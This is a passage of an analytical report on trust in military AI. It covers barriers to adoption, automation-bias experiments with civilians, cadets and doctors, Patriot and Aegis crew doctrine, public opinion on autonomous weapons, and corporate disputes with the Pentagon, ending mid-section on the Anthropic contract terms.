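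The Army kept the program going until 2025 anyway. Steckler's squadron won an award as the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing the Shadow with helicopters, and Army publications were still praising the idea in 2024. Commanders had no good channel for reporting that it didn't work, and the Army rewarded those who persisted. Some of the units that were supposed to fight with the Shadow had stopped taking it along, even though the Army had officially adopted it as a partner for its helicopters.

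### How much of the delay is distrust?

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight overlapping groups but doesn't rank them by how much they stem from distrust. The third column below ranks them that way, and the last column gives Steckler's view of what would happen in a total war against an adversary such as China.

| Barrier | An example | Part played by soldiers' distrust | In a total war |
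|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection models that fit on a drone perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | None at first, though failures create distrust | More money helps, but some problems remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Some, mixed with habit and career interests | Fades after early resistance |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator, a program to field thousands of drones by August 2025, delivered hundreds | Little | Speeds up greatly |
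| Political obstacles | Google employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, and Google let its contract lapse | Little; the distrust is among civilians | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer said building drones in the US costs 100 times more, because of limits on Chinese parts | None | Largely remains |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, needed six years from first flight to clearance for operations | Indirect; tests give soldiers reasons to trust | Shorter, but a minimum stays |
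| Integration | The warship captain who delayed the update | Large | Takes months or years |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for clearance to fire | Some, mixed with law and accountability | Speeds up, but remains |

Soldiers' distrust is central to only one of the eight barriers and contributes to two or three more. Even if every American soldier trusted AI, the military would still lack cheap batteries and motors made outside China, and its procurement offices would work as they do now. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, reported in November that many Army units aren't built to use the extra data the Army wants them to work with, which is another obstacle that trust wouldn't remove.

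Other barriers to adoption can also cause distrust, so it is hard to tell how much distrust itself slows adoption. Rushed purchases produce bad equipment, which makes soldiers doubt the equipment they receive later. The Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly three quarters in 2025, and Steckler worries that weaker testing will discourage soldiers from using new systems. If that happens, their reluctance would look like an attitude problem in a survey, even though the staff cuts led to it.

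Steckler argues that trust will ultimately determine how widely the military uses AI, but Steckler's own evidence suggests that this is true only at a late stage of adoption. While factories and procurement rules limit the supply of autonomous drones, winning soldiers' trust will do little to speed adoption. Once the drones arrive in large numbers, soldiers' willingness to use them could become the main limit. Trust should become the limit sooner for software such as chatbots, which avoids most of the industrial barriers.

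War also changes attitudes toward new technology. Ukrainian leaders initially resisted small piloted attack drones because they looked low-tech, until soldiers at the front insisted on having them. Asked about the risk of technology failing there, one soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Soldiers who can throw away a cheap drone after one failure don't need to trust it much beforehand, but that doesn't work for a fighter jet or the software that defends a ship.

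### Can orders and results stand in for trust?

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is the strongest American case of rapid adoption. US commanders have used it to choose targets in the war with Iran. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, gave rough figures for its speed. Staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day without computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after the military added Anthropic's language model Claude.

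If the official is right, officers' doubts about AI did not prevent a fiftyfold increase. Maven may have avoided the Shadow's fate for several reasons. A central headquarters decided to use it, so nobody had to persuade hundreds of separate units. Like Project Maven before it, it threatens few officers' status and leaves the decision to strike with a person. It therefore resembles the kind of system that Lushenko's officers trusted, which handles information under human control.

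The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, according to Steckler, or about 340 a day. That is under 7 percent of the 5,000 a day that Maven's users can reportedly process. Something other than Maven's capacity must have set the pace, such as the supply of aircraft and bombs, the number of targets worth hitting or the time commanders needed to approve strikes. Commanders remain responsible for each strike, as the US military's investigation of an airstrike on a school in Minab shows. Past a certain point, a faster system would only add to the targets waiting for commanders to approve.

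Faster targeting did not bring victory either. Steckler finds that the bombing struggled to produce good strategic results, and Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues more bluntly that air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. Officers have no proof from this campaign that AI wins wars, but they have seen it process targets quickly, and that may be enough to make them use it for this purpose again.

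Orders seem to work best when they only require people to try something. Hegseth has promised an "AI-first" military. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes an Uncle Sam-style recruiting poster in the Pentagon with the words "I want YOU to use AI". The chatbot platform GenAI.mil reached 1.5 million users in about six months. But fewer than a third of them seemed to use it nearly every day in September, which suggests that many people log in without making it part of their work.

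Leaders can also create the appearance of trust. Lushenko points out that soldiers take their cues from their superiors, so a soldier might use a system or express confidence in it because the unit expects it. Other research has found that people who start out trusting AI lose some of that trust as they see it make mistakes. Use could therefore rise after an order and then fall, or the system could be adopted only on paper, as the Army's Shadow was. Smith (2026) included Hegseth's promise in an article on an Air Force base's own website, but the headline, *Trust Cannot Be Coded*, suggests that technology alone won't be enough.

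Good results should build trust better than orders do, because they give people a reason to trust the system. But results take time and are hard to interpret. An analyst whose AI-selected targets have all passed review has some evidence that the system selects targets well, while a commander who hears that it processed 5,000 targets has learned only that it is fast.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US military had to decide how far to trust automated weapons long before the current wave of AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two air defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors toward them, and they offer similar levels of automation. At the lowest level, the crew identifies each object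 on the radar. At the highest, the system fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless someone stops it.

The two services organized their crews around opposite assumptions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave crews very little time to decide. Patriot had also gained a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. A later review criticized its training for relying on "rote drills" at the expense of judgment. Kahn and colleagues conclude that Patriot operators came to react quickly and trust the system without question.

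During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In one, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and technical failures, including how the Army operated the system.

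In some of these incidents Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing at an object that the system had wrongly identified. That person had little training in when to disagree with the system, so its identification determined the decision in practice, even though the arrangement formally met a requirement for human control.

The Navy relied more on its sailors. Several trained people help identify each object on an Aegis ship's radar, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones may be faulty.

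Skeptical sailors can still make deadly mistakes. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats when its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Investigators found that the ship's Aegis system had worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

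Under the manual, sailors had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the equipment gave no correct response. This shows that distrust of a machine can make people quicker to fire. The manual dates from three years after the shootdown, however, so it is weak evidence of what the Navy taught the *Vincennes* crew.

Each approach's death toll comes from a few events over decades, which is too few to rank the two. The services also face different conditions. A Patriot crew has less time to respond to a ballistic missile than a ship usually has to respond to an aircraft, and a cruiser has more people to draw on than a Patriot battery. The comparison does show that two parts of one military, with similar technology, can make very different choices about how much to trust it, a difference that a single figure for "American trust in AI" would hide.

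Both services adopted their systems and have kept them for decades. The Navy's wariness required it to put trained people on every watch, but doesn't appear to have delayed Aegis. Organized distrust of this kind may therefore affect how a military uses automation more than how soon it adopts it, at least when a serious threat makes doing without automation unattractive.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. A background essay from the Hoover Institution (2025) points out that Patriot meets the US definition of autonomy but contains no AI in the modern sense. Engineers wrote its rules, and an instructor can teach them to a crew. Nobody can list a neural network's rules in the same way, so it is harder to teach a crew when to doubt it.

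### Will the Air Force trust agents?

In 2026 the Air Force has been arguing over a similar choice about AI agents. Tucker (2026) reported in September in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions, which the warship captain lacked, according to Steckler.

Part of the argument for trusting AI is that officers may have too little time to decide without it. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, a report on an Air Force conference, Barrett (2026) quotes Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, on defending bases against drone swarms. An officer may have only seconds to react and worry mostly about running out of interceptors. Hiatt wants that officer to trust the system enough to push the button, and expects humans to take part in the decision at first but not eventually. Epirus sells counter-drone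 weapons and so has an interest in this outcome, but the time pressure is real. Other speakers worried about enemy AI agents that are fast and reckless because they don't have the same oversight.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's command-and-control programs, recommends narrow uses of AI, at least at first, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. In such uses, operators have a good idea of what the answer should look like and can second-guess the system. At the Air & Space Forces Association's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* panel, Colonel Timothy Helfrich wanted agents to deliver the right data to the people who buy weapons. Errors in that work are annoying, but there is usually time to find them.

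Cropsey's method builds trust by letting people check the machine's work, which suits planning and paperwork. It can't do much for an officer facing a drone swarm, who has no time to check anything. That officer's trust has to come from earlier evidence, such as tests, exercises or a record in other units. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, seems to accept this. In July he compared machines with human operators and said, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). Defense News reported the same month that Kendall also sees simulations and exercises as the key to airmen's trust in the uncrewed jets that will fly beside crewed fighters.

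Simulations help only if they resemble real combat and pilots can report what they see in them. The Shadow's crews had plenty of experience with their drone, but the Army didn't act on what they had learned for years. To remedy this, Plummer has suggested that Congress require a formal assessment of operators' trust before an AI system goes into production or deployment. Operators would judge, for instance, whether the system works with poor communications, reduces their mental workload and fails gracefully. The Pentagon's chief AI officer could hold back programs that operators don't trust.

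A requirement like this would formally allow distrust to slow adoption, and some officials would resist it while they believe they are in a race. The requirement could also save time. An honest assessment by Apache crews might have ended the Shadow pairing years before 2025 and freed the money and crews for a drone they were willing to take to war.

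## Does technical literacy raise trust in AI or temper it?

Technical literacy probably raises trust in AI at low levels of knowledge and tempers it at high levels. In the largest experiment on the question, people who knew a little about AI followed its advice somewhat more often than people who knew nothing, and the few who knew a lot seem to have followed it less. But a military also needs to know whether people follow AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and there is less evidence on that.

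### Friend or enemy?

The experiment comes from the paper in which Horowitz and Kahn defined automation bias. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China they surveyed only city dwellers.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They practiced on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the aircraft's features hidden.

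After most answers, participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could keep their answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn told them either that the adviser had gone through extensive testing and training or that it was still in testing. They randomized the type of adviser, the description of its testing, and whether its advice was correct. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

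They also scored each participant's AI background from 0 to 1. Familiarity, such as having heard about AI from friends or in the news, made up two-fifths of the score. Experience, such as programming, or using common applications and recognizing that they run on AI, made up another two-fifths. The last fifth came from two quiz questions, which counted for less because only 25 people answered both correctly. The score therefore measures everyday acquaintance with AI more than skill.

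Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. They predicted that people with no background in AI would avoid it, people with a little would trust it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

### Working the curve

Their regression fits this expectation with a simple formula. When the adviser is an AI, the log-odds of changing an answer shift by

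1.289x − 1.547x²

where x is the background score and the other variables stay fixed. The expression is largest at x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. People with a score of zero changed their answers 20 percent of the time, which is odds of 0.25. At the peak the log-odds are 0.27 higher, which multiplies the odds by 1.31 and gives 25 percent.

| Background score | Who has it | Predicted rate of switching |
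|---|---|---|
| 0 | People with no AI background | 20% |
| 0.20 | The median participant | 23% |
| 0.31 | Three-quarters of participants score below this | 24% |
| 0.42 | The peak of the curve | 25% |
| 0.86 | The highest score in the summary statistics | 19% |
| 1 | Nobody | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn report that switching falls to 16 percent at the highest level of background, but that figure is for a score of 1, which no participant reached. The highest participant score was 0.86, or 0.90 according to another part of their text, and the formula gives about 19 percent for either. So among participants, switching rises by about five points as background increases, then returns to roughly where it started.

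The decline is also less certain than the rise, because at least three-quarters of participants are on the rising side and the formula's squared term forces the curve to turn down eventually, even if reliance only levels off. The raw averages do fall beyond a score of about 0.31, which suggests that the decline is real. But they peak near the average score of 0.22, well before the formula does, so it is hard to say how much AI background is enough to make people more careful. These numbers come from the 2023 preprint. The abstract of the 2024 version in *International Studies Quarterly* describes Horowitz and Kahn's findings in the same way.

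Familiarity with AI had a larger effect than knowledge of it. The switching rate rose from 19 percent among the least familiar people to a peak of 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent. For quiz knowledge, it rose from 22 percent to only 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent in the top group, which had at most 25 people. Merely hearing about AI seems to make people more willing to follow it.

### What testing, trust and self-confidence changed

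People switched more often when the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. A tested human persuaded them most. But when the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI, perhaps because they expected even an unfinished algorithm to do better than an untrained analyst.

Participants who scored below the median on a separate scale of trust in AI followed tested and untested algorithms at similar rates, while those above it followed the tested one substantially more. If soldiers respond similarly, publishing test results will mostly persuade people already open to AI. The regressions complicate this slightly, because when AI background is included, the coefficient on favorable sentiment toward AI is negative, though only weakly significant. Either people who like AI switched a little less than others with the same background, or the scale is reversed in that model.

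Self-confidence made people harder to persuade. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every picture right. The perfect scorers followed the tested algorithm more often than the untested one, about 20 percent of the time compared with about 16 percent.

### Is switching a mistake?

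Switching shows that someone relied on the adviser, but it shows automation bias only if they relied on it more than its record warranted. In this experiment, four of the eight kinds of advice were wrong by design, so an adviser was right about half the time, however it was described. Participants had no way of knowing this. On their own, they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. For the average participant, changing an answer therefore made little difference to accuracy.

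The same rate of switching to an AI's answer can be too high or too low, depending on the AI's accuracy. In a hypothetical case, an analyst is right 70 percent of the time and an AI 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 34 cases out of 100, and the AI will be right in 27 of those. An analyst who can't tell which 27 should switch all 34 times, so 25 would be too few. If the AI were right only half the time, the analyst should never switch without some other reason, and 25 times would be far too many.

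Horowitz and Kahn's appendix has a better measure, which compares useful switches (from a wrong answer to a right one) with harmful switches (from right to wrong) among people who had done badly during practice. The share of switches that were useful rose from about half at the lowest levels of AI background to nearly 70 percent at the highest. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that literacy improves judgment, but it covers only part of the sample, and people with more AI background may differ in other ways, such as education.

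The experiment included participants from nine countries but provides limited evidence about differences between them. The regressions allow each country its own starting level but fit a single curve to all of them. The paper gives no separate results for each country, so readers cannot conclude from it that Chinese participants relied on AI more than Americans did.

The survey also dates from 2022, and many people now use chatbots at work. If their background scores have risen from around 0.2 toward 0.4, the curve implies that they rely on AI slightly more. That would apply to many of the Pentagon's half a million frequent users of generative AI, unless using a chatbot for a year teaches people about its errors in a way that the 2022 questions couldn't capture.

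### The same test at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn assumed that civilians would do the task much as soldiers would. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

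The cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, against 52 percent for the civilians, and changed their answers after advice 14 percent of the time, against 23 percent. In the easier rounds, where careful participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of cases and the civilians in 9.0 percent. In a regression limited to rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it hadn't, while civilians of the same age barely distinguished between the two.

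The cadets trusted AI about as much as the civilians did, with average scores of 0.61 and 0.59, but their opinions of it differed more. The cadets were more excited about AI and more likely to see benefits in it, but they also worried more about its dangers. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

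Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their regression gives some reason to doubt it. Once the regression accounts for whether someone was a cadet, none of AI background, attitudes to AI or practice scores predicts who followed wrong advice. With only 870 rounds, though, it could easily miss an effect of AI background as small as the one in the nine-country survey.

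The curve also fits the cadets badly. Their average background score was 0.41, or about 0.39 with the original study's weights. Both scores are close to the peak, where people should be most inclined to switch, but the cadets switched less than the civilians did. Something other than AI background must have made them careful. They had practiced making decisions with serious consequences, they expected to use such systems in war, and the Academy had selected them. They also took the survey three years later, after chatbots had made AI's mistakes widely familiar.

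Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as civilians did, roughly 44 and 45 percent of the time, and conclude that training reduces over-reliance without reducing aversion. The finding on aversion is probably an artifact. Four of the nine conditions offered AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have received it about 524 times. The comparison covers 516 rounds, nearly all of them, so it must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The AI should have been right in about 258 rounds, so if all 229 counted rejections were of correct advice, cadets turned it down almost nine times in ten. It is more likely that the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. If so, the experiment doesn't show how averse to algorithms cadets are or give any basis for thinking that training leaves aversion unchanged.

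### Does training cure over-reliance?

The best trials of people with AI training come from medicine, where researchers can check a diagnosis against a known answer. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a seminar announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, credits an AI literacy program with raising doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. But according to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), all the doctors were to have at least ten hours of training, and the groups differed in whether they could use ChatGPT. The gain therefore shows how much a chatbot can help trained doctors, but not how much the training contributed.

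AI training did not protect doctors when the chatbot was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which some doctors received advice that contained errors and were free to ignore it. According to KAUST, confident but incorrect diagnoses lowered their accuracy by 14 points. KAUST describes the comparison group as doctors without assistance, but according to the trial's abstract, they received error-free AI advice. If the abstract is right, part of the 14-point difference may come from the comparison group benefiting from good advice.

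Experience in the task itself helps more, though not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. Ten correct suggestions were enough to establish the AI's credibility, and a military exercise that tests a system only on easy cases could do the same.

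Designers can also reduce over-reliance by changing when people see AI advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that showing the advice later, or only in some cases, made people rely less on wrong advice but also ignore correct advice more often. Warnings may have less of a downside. In three experiments set in a medical context, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that telling people about an AI's errors and biases made them less likely to adopt those biases. A useful test of any such measure would count both wrong advice accepted and correct advice rejected, since a warning that made an air-defense crew reject all advice would also lower its rate of automation bias.

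An organization can sometimes calibrate trust for its members. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The computer sets the right angle for the aircraft, and a pilot who corrects it by hand is more likely to crash. The pilots don't need to understand the software, because the Navy has compared computer and manual control and written the result into the flight manual. This works for an event as repetitive as a launch, provided the testing is sound. It is riskier when conditions vary, as the Army found with Patriot.

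### Familiarity makes people want AI, except in weapons

Literacy affects people's reliance on a system's advice differently from their support for a government having the system. For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about autonomous cars, surgery, cyber defense and weapons. In the 2020 survey, they scored people from 0 to 5 on their use and knowledge of AI.

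Moving from a low to a high score raised support for autonomous cars by 9 percent, for surgery by 10 percent and for cyber defense by 6 percent. Neither a higher score nor military service made a significant difference to support for autonomous weapons, though only about a tenth of the sample had served. The surveys were done before ordinary people used language models, and the questions were about systems that almost no one had seen.

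Using AI at home or at work predicted support for autonomous cars, surgery and even weapons, but performance on the quiz, which may have been too difficult, didn't predict support for any of the four applications. The overall finding on weapons therefore combines measures that gave different results. More than 60 percent of people who had used a ride-hailing app supported autonomous cars, compared with 42 percent of those who hadn't, presumably because app users were already accustomed to letting someone else drive.

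The paper's title says that familiarity also breeds contempt, but there is less evidence for this. People were generally less willing to use autonomous cars and surgery themselves than to support them as policy. People without a driver's license supported autonomous cars slightly more than drivers did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The idea is still plausible for the military, where a pilot has more reason than a clerk to object to software that flies aircraft. It also fits the Navy's preference for a refueling drone over an armed one.

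### Faster or better?

Some kinds of technical literacy seem to speed up AI adoption, while others seem to improve how people use it. Everyday use makes people more open to AI, and an army can encourage such use cheaply by giving everyone a chatbot. This should speed up adoption in office software and cyber defense, where familiarity raises support. The nine-country experiment suggests that everyday use also makes people somewhat more likely to follow the machine, whether it is right or wrong.

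Good judgment about when to follow AI seems to require more than technical literacy. The cadets had it, and their advantage doesn't appear to come from knowing about AI. The experienced radiologists had better judgment than the novices, which came from years of reading mammograms. Such training is slow, and people who have had it may overrule a system more often and ask for more evidence before they accept one. A force that requires this training will probably adopt AI later than one that hands out software after a day's instruction, but use it better.

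The need for this slower kind of training may grow as AI improves. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, a 2026 interview, Horowitz points out that people soon notice when an algorithm is no better than a coin toss. An algorithm that is right nine times in ten is harder to challenge, and its users get less practice at recognizing its errors.

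## Can public distrust hold back a government's military use of AI?

Public distrust has done little so far to slow the military use of AI, although it could matter more for fully autonomous weapons than for other uses. Citizens who distrust a targeting program can't leave it switched off, as a soldier can, so they have to act through someone else, such as a legislator who controls the budget, a judge, or an engineer at the company that writes the software. In the United States, members of all three groups have opposed the Pentagon over AI since 2018. The Pentagon has lost two important suppliers in these disputes but found others both times.

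### How firm is the opposition?

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter used a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans to test the advocacy group Human Rights Watch's claim that the public finds autonomous weapons shocking. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter?*, 55 percent opposed the weapons, nearly 40 percent strongly, and 53 percent supported a new campaign to ban them.

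Michael Horowitz repeated a version of Carpenter's question in a 2016 survey experiment but gave some respondents a reason why a military might want the weapons. Opposition weakened when the weapons would protect soldiers or when rivals were developing them. In a 2018 survey that Horowitz and colleagues cite, 30 percent of respondents supported developing AI for warfare. Support rose to 45 percent, still less than a majority, if adversaries were developing similar weapons.

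In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz's questions steered people toward weighing costs and benefits. Horowitz replied on the same blog in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), crediting Carpenter's survey as the starting point for the experiment. One of Horowitz's own findings lends some support to the objection. Cost-benefit questions raised support even among people who learned that the weapons would be less effective than human forces, according to a student newspaper's account of a talk (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News). If so, the way the questions directed people's attention mattered more than the benefits themselves.

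The two surveys probably measure different things. Carpenter recorded people's first reactions, while Horowitz recorded their opinions after they had heard one side's arguments. A government that wants autonomous weapons will make those arguments, so first reactions overstate the resistance it will face. But in a public debate, opponents of the weapons will also make arguments, which Horowitz's respondents didn't hear.

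### Errors matter more than principles

*Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!*, from Peace Research Center Prague, summarizes research by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka on which objections to autonomous weapons influence public opinion. People were initially averse to autonomous weapons but quickly came to favor them when the weapons were less likely than human operators to misidentify a target. Two of the main ethical arguments had little effect: that no commander could properly answer for what the machine did, and that it is undignified for a machine to kill a person.

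The same researchers and Anja Dahlmann then ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, varying the risk of error and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk affected people's views similarly in all four countries, and the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. The result on enemies is compatible with Horowitz, since people may care more about whether an enemy has the same weapons than about who it is.

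These experiments suggest that much of the public's opposition comes from expecting the machines to make mistakes. Good test results can change that expectation, though they wouldn't change the minds of people who object on principle. However, people in an experiment accept the error rate that the researchers give them, whereas citizens would have to believe their government's figure. A government that few people trust could therefore have a very accurate weapon and still fail to persuade the public.

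### Trust in AI and support for military AI

People's attitudes toward AI in general may not match their attitudes toward its military use. Someone who fears AI, for example, might still want their own army to have it first. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, measured both attitudes in the same people. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them in January 2026, 1,000 each in Britain, China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and the United States.

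Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The mildest was analyzing satellite images to find supply routes, and the most extreme was a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. In every country, people preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones and rated the fully autonomous weapon lowest, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues note that the question described a defensive system and that an offensive one would probably have met more opposition.

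They then looked at which attitudes went with support. The table puts three of them on a common scale, where a number further from zero means a closer link and a minus sign means less support.

| Attitude | All six uses | Fully autonomous weapon only |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as beneficial to society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Sees AI as a risk to society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Objects on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions | −0.02 | −0.17 |

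People's general opinion of AI best predicted their opinion of military AI, followed by their willingness to use military force. Principled objections to autonomous weapons lowered support for those weapons but made almost no difference to people's overall opinion of military AI. This suggests that campaigners against "killer robots" have a sympathetic audience, but that audience would mostly accept AI for intelligence work or for suggesting targets.

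People who saw AI as a greater risk to society were slightly more supportive of its military use, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. One of their explanations is a security dilemma, in which people who think AI is powerful and dangerous want their own country to have it because others will. Another is that people who rate AI as risky are just those who think it is important. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, public fear of AI would push governments toward adopting it, and a politician who warned voters about AI could increase support for the military's AI budget.

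People who see benefits in AI probably also tend to trust it more, though the two attitudes are distinct. If so, a country's experience of AI in offices, schools and hospitals may affect its defense policy. Bad experiences with civilian AI could make voters warier of military AI, even without any news from the battlefield. The survey can't confirm this because it recorded each person's attitudes only once.

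Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support, and the rest was between people in the same country. Support was higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe, and the gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was narrower. However, Chinese respondents may be less willing than others to criticize their military in an online survey. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more supportive of military AI. Each extra point of distrust on a seven-point scale added 0.04 or 0.05 points of support, so someone who completely distrusted Russia would be only about a quarter to a third of a point more supportive than someone who completely trusted it.

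### Legislatures and budgets

Legislatures have the most direct power over military AI, because they can refuse to pay for it. The US Congress has mostly asked for information instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Until 2029 it must also report every year on any lethal autonomous weapons it approves or deploys. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander can meet that requirement by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the military's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be, though some members had introduced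 bills.

Some evidence suggests that officials pay attention to public opinion on military matters. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public resistance made officers wary of recommending the use of force. But decisions about going to war are much more visible to voters than software purchases. Few people know which programs their army uses, and it seems unlikely that many would choose a candidate on that basis.

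Legislators spoke up in February 2026, when the Pentagon's quarrel with the AI company Anthropic became public. Senator Elissa Slotkin said the quarrel was happening because Congress had set no clear limits on AI in lethal weapons, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). Advocacy groups wrote to congressional committees, asking them to summon Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to testify and to demand documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies. The groups argued that Americans should not need a private company as "the last line of defense" for their rights, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026).

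### Google's protest and its return to military work

Employees at AI companies have had more effect than voters. In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video program, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated accepted international norms.

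The few thousand engineers who protested were a small minority of Google's staff and didn't represent the American public. Their rare skills and ability to easily find work elsewhere gave them influence that a majority of Carpenter's respondents lacked.

Employee protests changed Google's behavior for several years but didn't stop Project Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other companies, including Palantir. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google executive, justified the change by saying that companies and governments in democracies should work together because of the global competition for leadership in AI. Five months later, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

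Google employees may have delayed the company's military work by six or seven years. The effect on the Pentagon was much smaller and is hard to measure, because nobody knows how much better Maven would have been with Google's engineers. Google's explanation in 2025 resembles the argument that swayed Horowitz's respondents, that rivals will build the technology anyway.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

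The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over the contract terms for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

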